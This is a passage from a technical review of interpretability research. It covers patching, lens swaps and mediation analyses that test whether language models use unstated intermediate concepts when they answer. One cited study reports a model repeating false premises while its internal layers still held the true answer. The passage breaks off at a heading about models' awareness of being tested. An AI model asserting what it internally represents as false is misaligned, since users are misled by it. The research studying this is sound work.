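Neel Nanda, who worked with Zhang on the comparison of patching techniques, considers a subtler version of this problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had invited him and other outside researchers to comment on the work. His example is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The vector for Paris might be roughly a general direction for Frenchness plus a direction for capital cities, and the vector for France might be Frenchness plus a direction for countries. A model could then work out in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two directions.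 Swapping France for another country would change the answer because it changes the Frenchness, even though the model never looked up any country's capital.

On this account, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle concept worked much better than swapping the answer, so Nanda considers the account unlikely. However, he also reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and on some prompts there the two swaps worked about equally well. On those prompts, a successful swap doesn't show whether the model takes two steps in sequence or combines two pieces of information in parallel.

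Arithmetic separates the steps more clearly. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, which requires computing 21 and then 42. The 21 reached the top of the lens readout first, about 71% of the way through the network, followed by 42 about eight percentage points later and 49 in the final layers. Patching experiments showed that the model used the numbers at those same depths, and adding associations in parallel would not produce this order.

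### Which part of the representation has the effect?

The swaps show that lens vectors can redirect an answer, but another vector for the same concept might work equally well. So the researchers built a vector for each middle concept without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations over prompts with different hints at China and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the middle concepts. Because the questions differ, no single answer should contribute much to the vector.

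They then split each vector into a J-space component, made of 25 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for 10–15% of the vector's variance. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-step prompts and counted how often the answer changed to match the replacement.

| What the researchers swapped | Prompts on which the answer flipped |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
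| J-space components | 61% |
| Remainders | 28% |
| Remainders, with J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The remainder had some effect even though it excludes the J-space component, possibly because later layers detect the new concept in the remainder and write it into J-space. Clamping the relevant J-space coordinates prevents this. It removed most of the effect, so most of the flips that the remainder caused depended on J-space. An experimenter who had used only the remainder would have concluded that the middle step matters on only about a quarter of the prompts.

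As in the tests of verbal report, the J-space component has a built-in advantage, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. It is less obvious that a swap should work as well as one using the lens vectors after discarding 85–90% of the vector's variance. The clamp might also block more than the middle concept, because it covers every token in the vector's J-space component. If one of those tokens were the answer, the clamp would interfere with the answer directly.

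### Removing what the lens reads

Swapping the middle concept for another tests whether the answer changes to match, and removing it tests whether the model can answer without it. In the Claude experiments, the researchers found the ten most active lens vectors at each token position and removed the activation's projection onto each, over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for any token that was among the ten most likely next tokens in an ordinary run, so that the removal would affect the reasoning rather than just delete the answer. Light, medium and heavy removal differed only in the range of layers.

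Sonnet 4.5 answered almost all of the two-step prompts correctly without removal, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero with heavy removal. The same procedure usually changed the model's predictions much less on ordinary text. Where it did change them, the predictions remained fluent but no longer reflected something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

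The researchers also tested the model on a set of fourteen tasks. Even heavy removal barely affected multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), judgements of sentiment and grammar, picking the odd one out, or finding an answer within a passage. But it reduced scores to well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on two-step questions, trivia questions, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and a simple cipher.

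The researchers see this as a division between shallow tasks and tasks that depend on inferred content, but the tasks also differ in format. The prompt supplies the possible answers, or the text that contains the answer, in the tasks where performance held up. The model has to come up with the words itself in the tasks where performance fell, which include trivia questions, many of which need only one fact. Removing the most active word-like directions might therefore impair word retrieval as well as reasoning.

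A result on school mathematics problems favours the researchers' interpretation. Removal harmed the model's performance much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. If removal had just made it harder for the model to produce words, it should have done more harm when the model wrote out its working, which takes many more words. But middle steps written on the page can substitute for those in the activations.

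Removal also can't show which concept the model needed. On the spider prompt, the ten most active vectors might include "legs" and "insect" as well as "spider", and losing any of them could make the answer wrong. The fall to nearly zero shows that two-step answers depend on something in J-space, and the swaps provide the evidence that this includes the middle concept.

### The lens in other models

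Two research groups have extended the lens to other kinds of models. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing a token, whereas ordinary transformers run each layer once. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted the lens to two looped models and, for comparison, to an ordinary model, Qwen3.6-27B. One of their test prompts is "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", where the unspoken middle step is Italy.

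Researchers found the unspoken middle step, Italy, in the middle layers of the ordinary model and again within the loops of Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. But in Ouro, a change to a concept lasts only if the researcher repeats it in every remaining loop. Each loop tends to reconstruct the original content, so after a patch in only one loop, a concept could seem not to matter when the model has merely restored it. Huginn-0125, which ran a four-layer core sixteen times in these experiments, carries its content forward instead. Changes to that content work only if the researcher makes them within about two passes of the layer that the lens targets.

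Two other results from Wang and Reid show that injecting a concept or removing a single direction can fail even when the model uses the concept, so neither is a fair test of whether it does. Huginn could put a concept into words in 98% of cases when it had computed the concept itself, but in none of 97 cases when the researchers injected it. In one experiment, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

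Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extend the lens to models that combine images with text. They show such a model a Canadian flag and ask for the country's capital. The word "Canada" appears in neither the image nor the question, so it is again an unspoken middle step. If the model uses this step, replacing Canada with Australia inside the model should change the answer from "Ottawa" to "Canberra".

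Swapping the vectors for two tokens may be too narrow here, because the image contains no word to tie the concept to one token. Huang and Wang therefore represent each country by a set of tokens, such as "Canada", "Canadian" and the Chinese word for Canada. They take the space spanned by both countries' token directions and patch the part of the activation that lies in it from the run on the Australian flag into the run on the Canadian flag.

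Unlike the spider swap, this gives the concept the value it has in a real counterfactual run. Huang and Wang report that such replacements can redirect answers that need several steps of reasoning, and that the effect generally grows with the size of the token sets.

A larger set of tokens captures more of the concept, but it may also capture more of the concepts related to it. When Huang and Wang chose the tokens automatically, a set of 25 for Canada included "maple". A set that broad might also capture Ottawa, and the replacement would then change the answer directly as well as the country. The timing comparison from the Claude experiments would be a useful check for this.

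### Doubts about the lens as a tool for intervention

In his contribution to Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and considers the two-step swaps some of the best evidence for this. He is more cautious about the lens, which he calls an approximation. It has no single vector for a concept such as 22 in models that split numbers into digits, and because it averages over many texts, its directions are noisy even for concepts it can find.

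He expects this noise to do more harm in interventions than in reading. Removing a noisy direction takes out only a fraction of the concept. Scaling up the vector to compensate also scales up its error, which may disturb something unrelated. So a failed swap is weak evidence against a middle step, and a swap that succeeds at double strength is weaker evidence for one than a swap that succeeds at ordinary strength.

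The other commentators mostly discuss how closely J-space resembles the global workspace, a theory of how the brain makes information available for conscious thought. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache accept the swaps as causal evidence and call such an experiment "a dream for neuroscientists". Patrick Butlin and his co-authors question whether the information reaches the whole network, as the theory requires. This disagreement does not affect the narrower claim about middle steps, because a concept can carry the effect of a prompt without reaching the whole network.

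Another worry is that lens vectors affect an answer by suppressing or promoting particular words at the output. Davide and Collovà (2026) give a plausible example of this in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*. They gave Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, prompts containing false statements. When a prompt assumed a falsehood and asked about something else, the model went along with the falsehood for 18 of 25 facts.

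In 25 cases, the model repeated a falsehood although the lens still showed the true answer in the model's middle layers. Removing the lens direction for the false word restored the true answer in 11 of them. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word or the direction for the true word restored none. Davide and Collovà conclude that the lens finds directions that control what the model says. But a model that can no longer easily say the false word may just output its next most likely word. Davide and Collovà also report the effect for directions taken directly from the unembedding matrix, which suggests that the intervention works close to the output.

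The study also compared the lens with a probe for truth. The probe was 77% accurate at layer 10, yet removing its direction restored no answers. The model may therefore represent truth without using it, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the two methods differed in both concept and layer. The probe detected truth in general, in an early layer, while the lens directions represented particular words in layers 19 to 29.

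Suppressing a word at the output can't explain the spider result. Neither "spider" nor "ant" is a possible answer to the question, and making "ant" a more likely output would not by itself raise the score of "6".

### Middle steps found without the lens

Other researchers have found middle steps with methods that do not depend on the lens. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) used puzzles that never state the question. The prompt "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," should continue with "Beijing", because each pair is a city and its country's capital. The country is the middle step, or bridge. Other puzzles start with universities or landmarks, or end with the country's telephone code instead of its capital. The researchers collected items from more than 40 countries and worked mainly with Gemma-2-27B, which needs about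 20 examples to solve the puzzles reliably.

Patching from one capital puzzle to another would change the country and the answer together. To separate them, the researchers patched between puzzles with different types of answer and sometimes different types of starting place. For example, one prompt asks for telephone codes and ends with "Oshawa", a Canadian city, so the answer is 1. Another asks for capitals and ends with "Florence", so the answer is Rome. If a component patched from the first prompt into the second carries the finished answer, the model should now answer 1. If it carries the country, the model should answer "Ottawa", which is correct for neither puzzle.

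They patched attention heads in pairs at the last token, and one pair in layer 24 stood out. When they patched it from puzzles about universities and telephone codes into puzzles about cities and capitals, the capital of the country in the original puzzle entered the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and became its first choice over 40% of the time. Before the patch, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

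This rules out the idea that these heads carry a finished answer, but they might still carry the name of the city or university, leaving later layers to find the country. To test this, the researchers compared the heads' outputs across prompts. For Italy and Spain, the outputs were similar whenever the country was the same, regardless of the type of place or the question. If the heads carried the place's name, their outputs would differ between an Italian university and an Italian landmark. Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to whether the question was about a capital or a telephone code, which fits a second step that looks up the requested fact.

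The result depends on the number of examples and the size of the model. With two examples in the prompt, patching the same heads had little effect, and the new capital often still ranked about 1,000th. Yet the heads' outputs already differed somewhat by country, so the middle concept was present even though the model made little use of it. Gemma-2-2B, which is much smaller and less accurate on the puzzles, had only a weak and noisy version of the mechanism. The researchers also found the mechanism in puzzles that link products, founders and headquarters through an unnamed company, although the 27-billion-parameter model was less accurate on those.

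Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, studied a middle step that is a quantity. Their prompts give a conference's first and last dates, such as January 13 and March 13, and ask when an equally long period starting on May 13 ends. The model has to infer the two-month interval, which the prompt never states, and add it to May.

They ran the model on every combination of the three months, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and separated the activation at the last token into parts. Let $\phi$ be that activation, $\mu$ its average over all combinations, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ the parts that depend on one month alone. The part that depends jointly on the first two months is

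$$h_{AB} = \mathbb{E}_C[\phi] - \mu - h_A - h_B,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_C$ is the average over the third month. If the activation represents the interval, that information has to be in $h_{AB}$, because neither month determines the interval without the other. A similar part, $h_{ABC}$, depends on all three months at once and can represent the answer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the right month was among the top three answers 85% of the time. Removing $h_{AB}$ reduced this most at layers 15 to 17, and removing $h_{ABC}$ reduced it sharply after layer 17. Arora and colleagues then discarded everything at the last token except the average and one of these parts. Keeping $h_{AB}$ preserved the model's performance until about layer 17. After that, keeping $h_{ABC}$ gave slightly better results than the unmodified model. The parts for the other two pairs of months were just as orderly, but removing them had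 little effect.

These results show the order of the two steps as well as their location. Removing $h_{AB}$ at layer 15 also stopped $h_{ABC}$ from forming later, so the model needed the interval to compute the answer. This is more direct evidence of a chain than a difference in timing, since two unrelated processes can happen one after the other. Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in six other models from four families, and the interval transferred between kinds of prompts, for example from hours to months.

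### A flip rate is not a share mediated

The 70% for Sonnet 4.5 is the proportion of prompts on which a swap changed the model's first choice. It does not mean that 70% of the effect passes through the middle step. That would be a share mediated, which measures how far the output moved on each prompt compared with how far it moves when the whole prompt changes.

The flip rate can differ widely from the average share of the effect that the middle concept carries. Suppose that the logit difference is 4 on every original prompt and −4 on every counterfactual prompt, so that the total effect is −8. An answer then flips when the indirect effect exceeds half of the total, because the logit difference falls below zero. The swap would flip every answer if the middle concept carried 60% of the effect on every prompt, but none if it carried 40%. If the share can instead vary across prompts between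 0 and 100%, a flip rate of 70% is compatible with an average share anywhere from 35% to 85%.

The swap also gives the "ant" concept the strength that "spider" had, rather than the strength a prompt about ants would produce. A flip rate can also understate the effect, because the new answer has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just the old answer.

The bridge experiments have a similar limitation. Besides ranks, *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* reports the change in the logit difference divided by its original value. A patch that moved the logit difference from 4 to −4 would score 200% on this measure. The total effect can't be the denominator instead, because "Ottawa" is not the right answer to either prompt. This design is therefore unsuited to measuring the heads' share of the effect, although it is the best one for identifying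 what they encode.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, report what share of an effect passes through a subspace of the model's activations. They gave Llama-3.1 70B up to 48 examples of descriptions paired with words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the right word is "moon". They looked for a subspace whose structure stays the same from the middle layers to the late ones. Then they corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the subspace component of the activation from the clean run. To calculate the share by the total indirect effect, they divided the recovery in the right word's log probability by the total loss from the corruption.

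With 24 examples, restoring the subspace recovered up to 91% of the loss from corrupting the descriptions in the examples, 88% of the loss from corrupting the words, and 98% of the loss from corrupting the new description. Recovery peaked at about layers 40 to 42 of 80. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions recovered much less.

These shares are high partly because the mediator is broad. The researchers chose the subspace from the directions in which activations vary most, so it should contain most of the difference between any two runs, and restoring most of that difference will restore most of the output. A random subspace controls for the number of dimensions but not for this variance. A better control would be a subspace with as much variance but a different structure.

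The task also has no unspoken middle step like the one in the spider prompt, because the concept the model infers is the word it has to say. The 98% therefore shows that the description's effect on the answer passes through this subspace, but not how much a two-step answer depends on its first step.

A transfer experiment by Xu and colleagues provides better evidence about content. They took the difference between two concepts in one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace from another set, and added it to the activation there. This shifted the model's preference from one word to the other by up to 17 units of log probability, nearly as much as patching within the same set. The difference between two concepts has much the same effect whichever examples the prompt contains.

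Removing the subspace did less damage than one might expect from the 98%. At the worst layers, the log probability of the right word fell by more than 1, so its probability fell by a factor of more than 2.7, but the model could often still do the task. Removal also had less effect as the researchers added examples, whereas keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all of the performance at most layers. Xu and colleagues attribute this to partly redundant routes to the answer.

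## When is a concept present although the answer does not depend on it?

On two-step questions, changing the unstated intermediate concept often changes the answer. Other experiments have found concepts that are easy to read from a model's activations but have little or no effect on its answer. The model may not need such a concept, or it may use the same information in a different form or place. Only some of the experiments separate these possibilities well.

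### The digits of a number in another base

In most language tasks, nobody knows which intermediate concepts a model ought to compute. Arithmetic avoids this problem, because the correct calculation has definite steps. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number $N$ from 0 to 999, a base $B$ from 2 to 30 and a digit position $D$, where position 0 is the rightmost digit. The answer is

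$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod $B$" means the remainder after dividing by $B$. For position 1 of 255 in base 16, dividing 255 by 16 gives about 15.94, rounding down gives 15, and the remainder is 15. A textbook algorithm would compute $B^D$, then the quotient $N/B^D$, then the rounded quotient, and finally the answer.

The three main networks had ten layers each and started from different random weights. They averaged 99.83% accuracy on number-base pairs absent from their training data. Linear probes then detected every step of the algorithm, in a plausible order. The probes are scored by $R^2$, the proportion of a quantity's variance that the probe predicts, where 1 is perfect.

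| Quantity | Where the probe did best | $R^2$ of the probe | $R^2$ of a regression on $N$, $B$ and $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | Token for $D$, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Quotient | Token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Rounded quotient | Token for $D$, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Position that predicts the answer's second digit, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last column shows how well a linear regression does given only the three numbers from the prompt. The probes do much better, so their accuracy doesn't come only from simple correlations with the input. However, Darade and Thorat also tested networks with random weights, and could read some of the quantities nearly as well there as after training. An untrained network still mixes its inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a probe may find a mixture that resembles the quotient.

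To find out what the answer depends on, they examined what passes from the token for $D$ to the positions where the network writes the answer. In the test prompts, that token comes just before the output, so only the output positions can read it. At every layer, the researchers replaced everything those positions read from the token with what the same positions read in a run on a second prompt. For example, suppose the second prompt changes 255 to 100, whose base-16 digit at position 1 is 6. If the output positions take the quotient from the token for $D$, they now receive 6.25 instead of 15.94, and the network should answer 6.

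| What differs in the second prompt | Network keeps its answer | Network gives the second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100% | 0% |
| Base | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position | 0% | 99.84% |

Almost all of the effect of changing the digit position therefore passes through the token for $D$. As far as changed answers can show, none of the effect of changing the number or the base does. The quotient depends on all three, so the output positions do not rely on the quotient at that token.

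To find out when the output positions need the token for $D$, the researchers blocked their access to it in different ranges of layers. Accuracy was 99.75% with access blocked in layers 4 to 9 and 91.04% for layers 2 to 9, but fell to 35.06% for layers 1 to 9. At layer 1, the output positions read the token's state after layer 0. The quotient was already fairly easy to decode that early, so the timing alone would not have ruled out that the answer depends on it.

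The researchers then searched for a smaller set of attention links that could do the task, keeping those whose removal hurt accuracy. About 20% of the links were enough for 93.4% accuracy. In this reduced network, the number, base and digit position travelled to the output positions along mostly separate routes. The three networks had learned nearly the same routes, sharing 17 of the 18 connections that the search found between token positions.

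Darade and Thorat's result concerns the quotient at the token for $D$. They did not analyze the output positions, where the network may still divide and take a remainder. They suggest that the quotient at $D$ could be a by-product of the transformer's design. Every position uses the same weights, so weights that combine the three numbers at the output positions may produce similar combinations elsewhere, where nothing uses them.

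### The language of a passage and the length of a line

A language model can also use a representation for one task and bypass it for another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment with eight passages whose language was evident but never stated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to do one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped the lens vector for that language with the vector for another one, at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage, swapping Spanish and French had these effects:

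| Task | Ordinary answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language switches (after the researchers inserted a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

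Across the eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task changed to fit the new language on nearly every trial, while the answers to the other two were largely unaffected. Even with only eight passages, this difference is too large to be sampling error.

The experiment shows that the continuation does not depend on the lens vector for "Spanish" at the question's tokens. The model still uses the passage's language when it continues in Spanish, and it can draw on the Spanish words in the prompt directly. Likewise, the inserted French sentence still differs from the sentences around it, whatever the question's tokens represent. A concept can therefore be present in a form that the answer does not depend on, while the same information affects the answer in another form.

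The second experiment used text with lines of regular length. A model continuing such text has to track the line length to break the next line in the right place. The researchers asked the model to continue the text, to say how many characters a line had, or to give the first letter of that number. For one passage, the model gave the number as "46" and the first letter as "F". When they swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties, these answers became "65" and "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The pattern held across eleven passages.

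The line length, unlike the passage's language, was hardly readable when the model did not have to report it. In that example, no number words appeared in the lens while the model continued the text. They appeared at 20 positions when it had to state the count, and at more when it had to convert the count to a letter, although in that task it never wrote the number. The model must have had some information about the length in all three tasks, because its lines broke at about the right place.

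The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than the unchanged Spanish, because the swap hardly changes the activation if both numbers are nearly absent from the lens. Still, information can guide behaviour without appearing in the lens. The same happened with grammar. When the model predicted the adjective "unacceptable" as the next word of a passage, "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

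### Counting shapes in an image

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a network and what its answer depends on. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes until it made no mistakes. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. An extra token called CLS gathers information from the patches, and the network uses this token to make its prediction.

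They then took an image with two shapes, A and B, and a copy without B. At each layer, they moved activations between the model's runs on the two images and checked whether the predicted count changed. They also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens.

| Token | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch containing a shape | Count hard to read, but patching changes the prediction | Count readable with over 90% accuracy, but patching has no effect |
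| CLS | Count readable with over 90% accuracy, but patching has no effect | Count readable, and patching changes the prediction |

Shape A looks the same in the one-shape and two-shape images. But when Huang and Chang copied its middle-layer activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the prediction rose from 1 to 2. By the middle layers, the activation at A must therefore have contained some information about the rest of the image.

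The position of each token in the network explains the inert cases fairly well. In the last layers, attention seems to have stopped moving information from the patches to CLS, so a patch can contain the right count without affecting the prediction. In the middle layers, CLS already contains a good estimate, but later layers keep adding information from the patches. If an experimenter changes only CLS, the patches still reflect the original image and can restore the original count. Huang and Chang present this explanation as preliminary.

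The low probe scores in the middle layers may partly reflect a harder test. A probe had to distinguish ten counts using a single token, whereas the patch only had to distinguish one shape from two. With more shapes, the patches carried only rough information about the count. Patching the rectangle's activation from a three-shape image into an image with just a rectangle raised the prediction from 1 to 2, but never to 3. Looking for mediators only where probes do well would have missed these patches.

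### Entropy and surprise in Llama

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct represents two closely related quantities, but only one of them seems to influence its output. The first is entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. It is zero when the model is certain. The second is surprise, which measures how unlikely the model considered the token it has just read. If that token had probability $p$, its surprise is $-\log p$.

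In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) sorted the model's activations into bins by entropy and, separately, by surprise, then averaged the activations in each bin. For both quantities, the averages formed an ordered curve, so an activation's position along the curve indicates how high the entropy or surprise is.

They then steered activations towards these averages. If the entropy representation controls the output, steering towards the average for a higher entropy should raise the output's entropy by about the same amount, giving a slope close to 1. The slope was 0.011 on chat prompts and 0.035 on web text. Across bins from 0 to 0.93 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the output's entropy moved by only 0.04 and 0.06 nats respectively. Steering towards the averages for surprise, by contrast, changed the output's entropy by roughly the value of the bin.

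The entropy steering covered layers 4 to 20 and moved activations by 1.5 times the distance between the bin's average and the overall average. The surprise steering covered layers 0 to 39 and moved them by half that distance. Steering strength is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in results, but the entropy representation might still have an effect above layer 20, where it was not steered.

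Ordinary text gave a similar result for surprise. G. and Lindsey added one token to a fixed text, choosing tokens that the model considered more or less likely, and measured its uncertainty about the token after that. With $S$ for the surprise of the added token, $H$ for the entropy before it and $\Delta H$ for the change in entropy, they found roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta,$$

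with $a$ positive and fairly similar in all the settings they tested. So a token that is more surprising than the model expected tends to make its next prediction less certain, which is also what steering does. They did not measure how much of this effect passes through the surprise representation.

An earlier computation that determines how certain the model will be may produce both the entropy representation and the output's entropy.

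### Why a readable concept can be inert

A concept can be readable from the final activation and still not affect the answer, because of its direction alone. Let $x$ be the final activation after the model's usual rescaling, and let $w_8$ and $w_6$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix for "8" and "6". The logit difference is $(w_8 - w_6)^\top x$, which depends only on the component of $x$ along $w_8 - w_6$. A concept encoded perpendicular to that direction has no effect on the choice between the two answers.

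Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, used this geometry to study emotion recognition. They played recordings from two speech collections to five models, which had to choose between happy, sad, angry and neutral. Across the ten combinations of model and collection, the models were right 47.4% of the time on average, but a linear probe on the activation from which they predicted the answer was right 75.2% of the time.

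Part of this gap arose because the models often chose the wrong option even though the emotion had influenced their scores for the four options. When the researchers fitted a better rule to those scores, accuracy rose by about 10 points on average. The wrong choices came partly from the models favouring some options regardless of the recording. A simple correction for this preference improved accuracy in all ten combinations without using labelled data. The remaining 18 points came from information that the probe could find in the activation but not in the relative scores of the options.

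To test whether the answers depended on this extra information, they paired recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. They split an intermediate layer's activation into a readout-aligned part, which lies in the space spanned by the four options' rows of the unembedding matrix, and a readout-external part, which is perpendicular to that space. They then replaced the activation's values along four directions at a time with those from the other recording.

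Replacing the readout-aligned directions changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than replacing four random directions. For the readout-external directions that best revealed the emotion, the difference was at most 2.1 points. Yet a probe using only three of those external directions identified the emotion in new speakers with 48–95% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

The choice of layer favoured the readout-aligned directions, because the researchers used the layer where applying the unembedding matrix directly gave the most accurate answers. In one of the ten combinations, they repeated the test at eight depths. At layer 20, the two kinds of replacement moved answers towards the other recording's emotion equally often. Closer to the output, the external directions had less effect, while the effect of the aligned directions grew to almost 50 points. Even at layer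 20, the external replacement usually shifted the option scores too little to change the model's choice, so a count of changed answers would understate its effect.

The geometry is less simple in earlier layers because later layers can move information from one direction to another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) gives a general account. Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector $v$ to an activation $h$. Let $J_h$ be the matrix of derivatives that converts $v$ into a change in the logits, and let $p$ be the vector of token probabilities. $J_h$ is computed for a single context, whereas the matrix behind the Jacobian lens is averaged over many.

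Mark the tokens that express the concept with a 1 in a vector $r$, and all others with a 0, so that $r^\top p$ is the concept's total probability. The derivative of the softmax function is $F_p = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which gives

$$r^\top \Delta p \;\approx\; r^\top F_p J_h v \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, J_h v) \;=\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(J_h v)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, J_h v)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

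The covariance, standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and correlation are computed over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The algebra works for any set of tokens. For the spider prompt, a researcher would mark "8" instead of words for spiders.

Capacity measures how much the added vector changes the logits relative to one another. It is zero if later layers do not use the vector or if the vector raises every logit equally. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Shafran and Geva found that capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of an activation's dimensions. These directions changed with the context. Linear-probe directions had only 38% more capacity than random ones, while difference-of-means directions had 90% more.

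Responsiveness equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the total probability that the concept's tokens already have. It is 0.5 when $q$ is 50% but only 0.01 when $q$ is 0.01%. It is therefore hard to steer a model toward words that the context makes very unlikely. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary.

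Alignment measures whether the vector raises the concept's tokens rather than others, and it is negative if the vector lowers them. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva added a direction for green at different positions and estimated the effect on the probability of "green" at the end. The last position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", so intervening at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of intervening at the last position.

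They then measured the three factors for 50 concepts in 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. For very small changes, these results follow from the formula, because the effect is the product of the three factors. The experiment shows that the formula is also a good guide for interventions of realistic size.

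They also trained probes that could use only high-capacity directions. These probes were slightly less accurate at detecting concepts, with a median of 90.4% compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, but steering with them worked better, by a median of 17% to 118% depending on the model. Much of what an ordinary probe learns therefore seems to help it detect the concept without helping to change the output.

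A concept can also seem to have no effect on the answer when a study measures only probabilities, because the probability of an unlikely answer barely changes even if the logit difference changes a good deal.

### What a failed intervention can show

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still own, and fewer after they have settled the loss. The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction between settled and paper outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The settled version scored higher along this direction in 91.1% of 756 new prompt pairs, and in 80.6% of 324 pairs that asked the model to choose a wager or an investment.

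Steering along the direction had no clear effect on the model's choices. The median change in the wager was zero at every steering strength. The average wager, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the researchers steered towards settled or paper outcomes. If the direction controlled risk-taking, reversing the steering should have had the opposite effect.

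This is weak evidence that Gemma's choices don't depend on the concept. The researchers steered at one layer and one token position, and they could not show that the steering changed the concept effectively. When they asked Gemma directly whether each outcome was settled or on paper, steering towards settled raised the proportion of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%. An intervention that barely changes the answer to a direct question about the concept can't be expected to show whether a wager depends on it. (This check also used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts repeated the instructions by mistake.)

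Settling a loss may also have had little effect on Gemma's wager. The experiments with ordinary prompts combined 25 models, whose choices did not follow the human pattern. If settling a loss does not change Gemma's wager, there is no change for an internal concept to mediate.

The passage-language experiment is stronger because the same swap worked on some questions and failed on others. If the lens vectors had been wrong, or the swap too weak, the model should have kept naming Spanish and García Márquez. The successes rule out those explanations, so the failures probably reflect a difference in how the model does the tasks. The base-digit experiment has the same advantage. The patch changed nearly every answer when the second prompt had a different digit position, so its failure for the number and the base can't be because the patch never works.

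G. and Lindsey found a similar contrast with surprise. They asked Llama whether someone else had written the beginning of its reply, and found that patching information from the user's prompt could reverse its answer. They split the patch's effect on the attention outputs into a part inside the space of the entropy and surprise averages and a part outside it. The part outside reproduced the patch's full effect, and the part inside did not change the answer. So although surprise affects how certain the model is about its next words, the patch did not change the answer through surprise. A larger change in surprise might still have affected the answer, because the test used only the change that the patch produced.

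Such contrasts are not conclusive, because two tasks can differ in more than their use of the concept. After a Spanish passage, French words are very unlikely, so the swap might have raised their logits without making the model write French. This explanation is less natural for the question about switching languages, where "no" is a plausible answer. The swap also left the passage's own tokens unchanged, so the model could still get the language from them. One could test both possibilities by extending the swap to the passage and measuring the logit difference between a French and a Spanish continuation. Other causes of failure, such as self-repair, can affect one task more than another.

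## How much of a decision passes through confidence or awareness of being tested?

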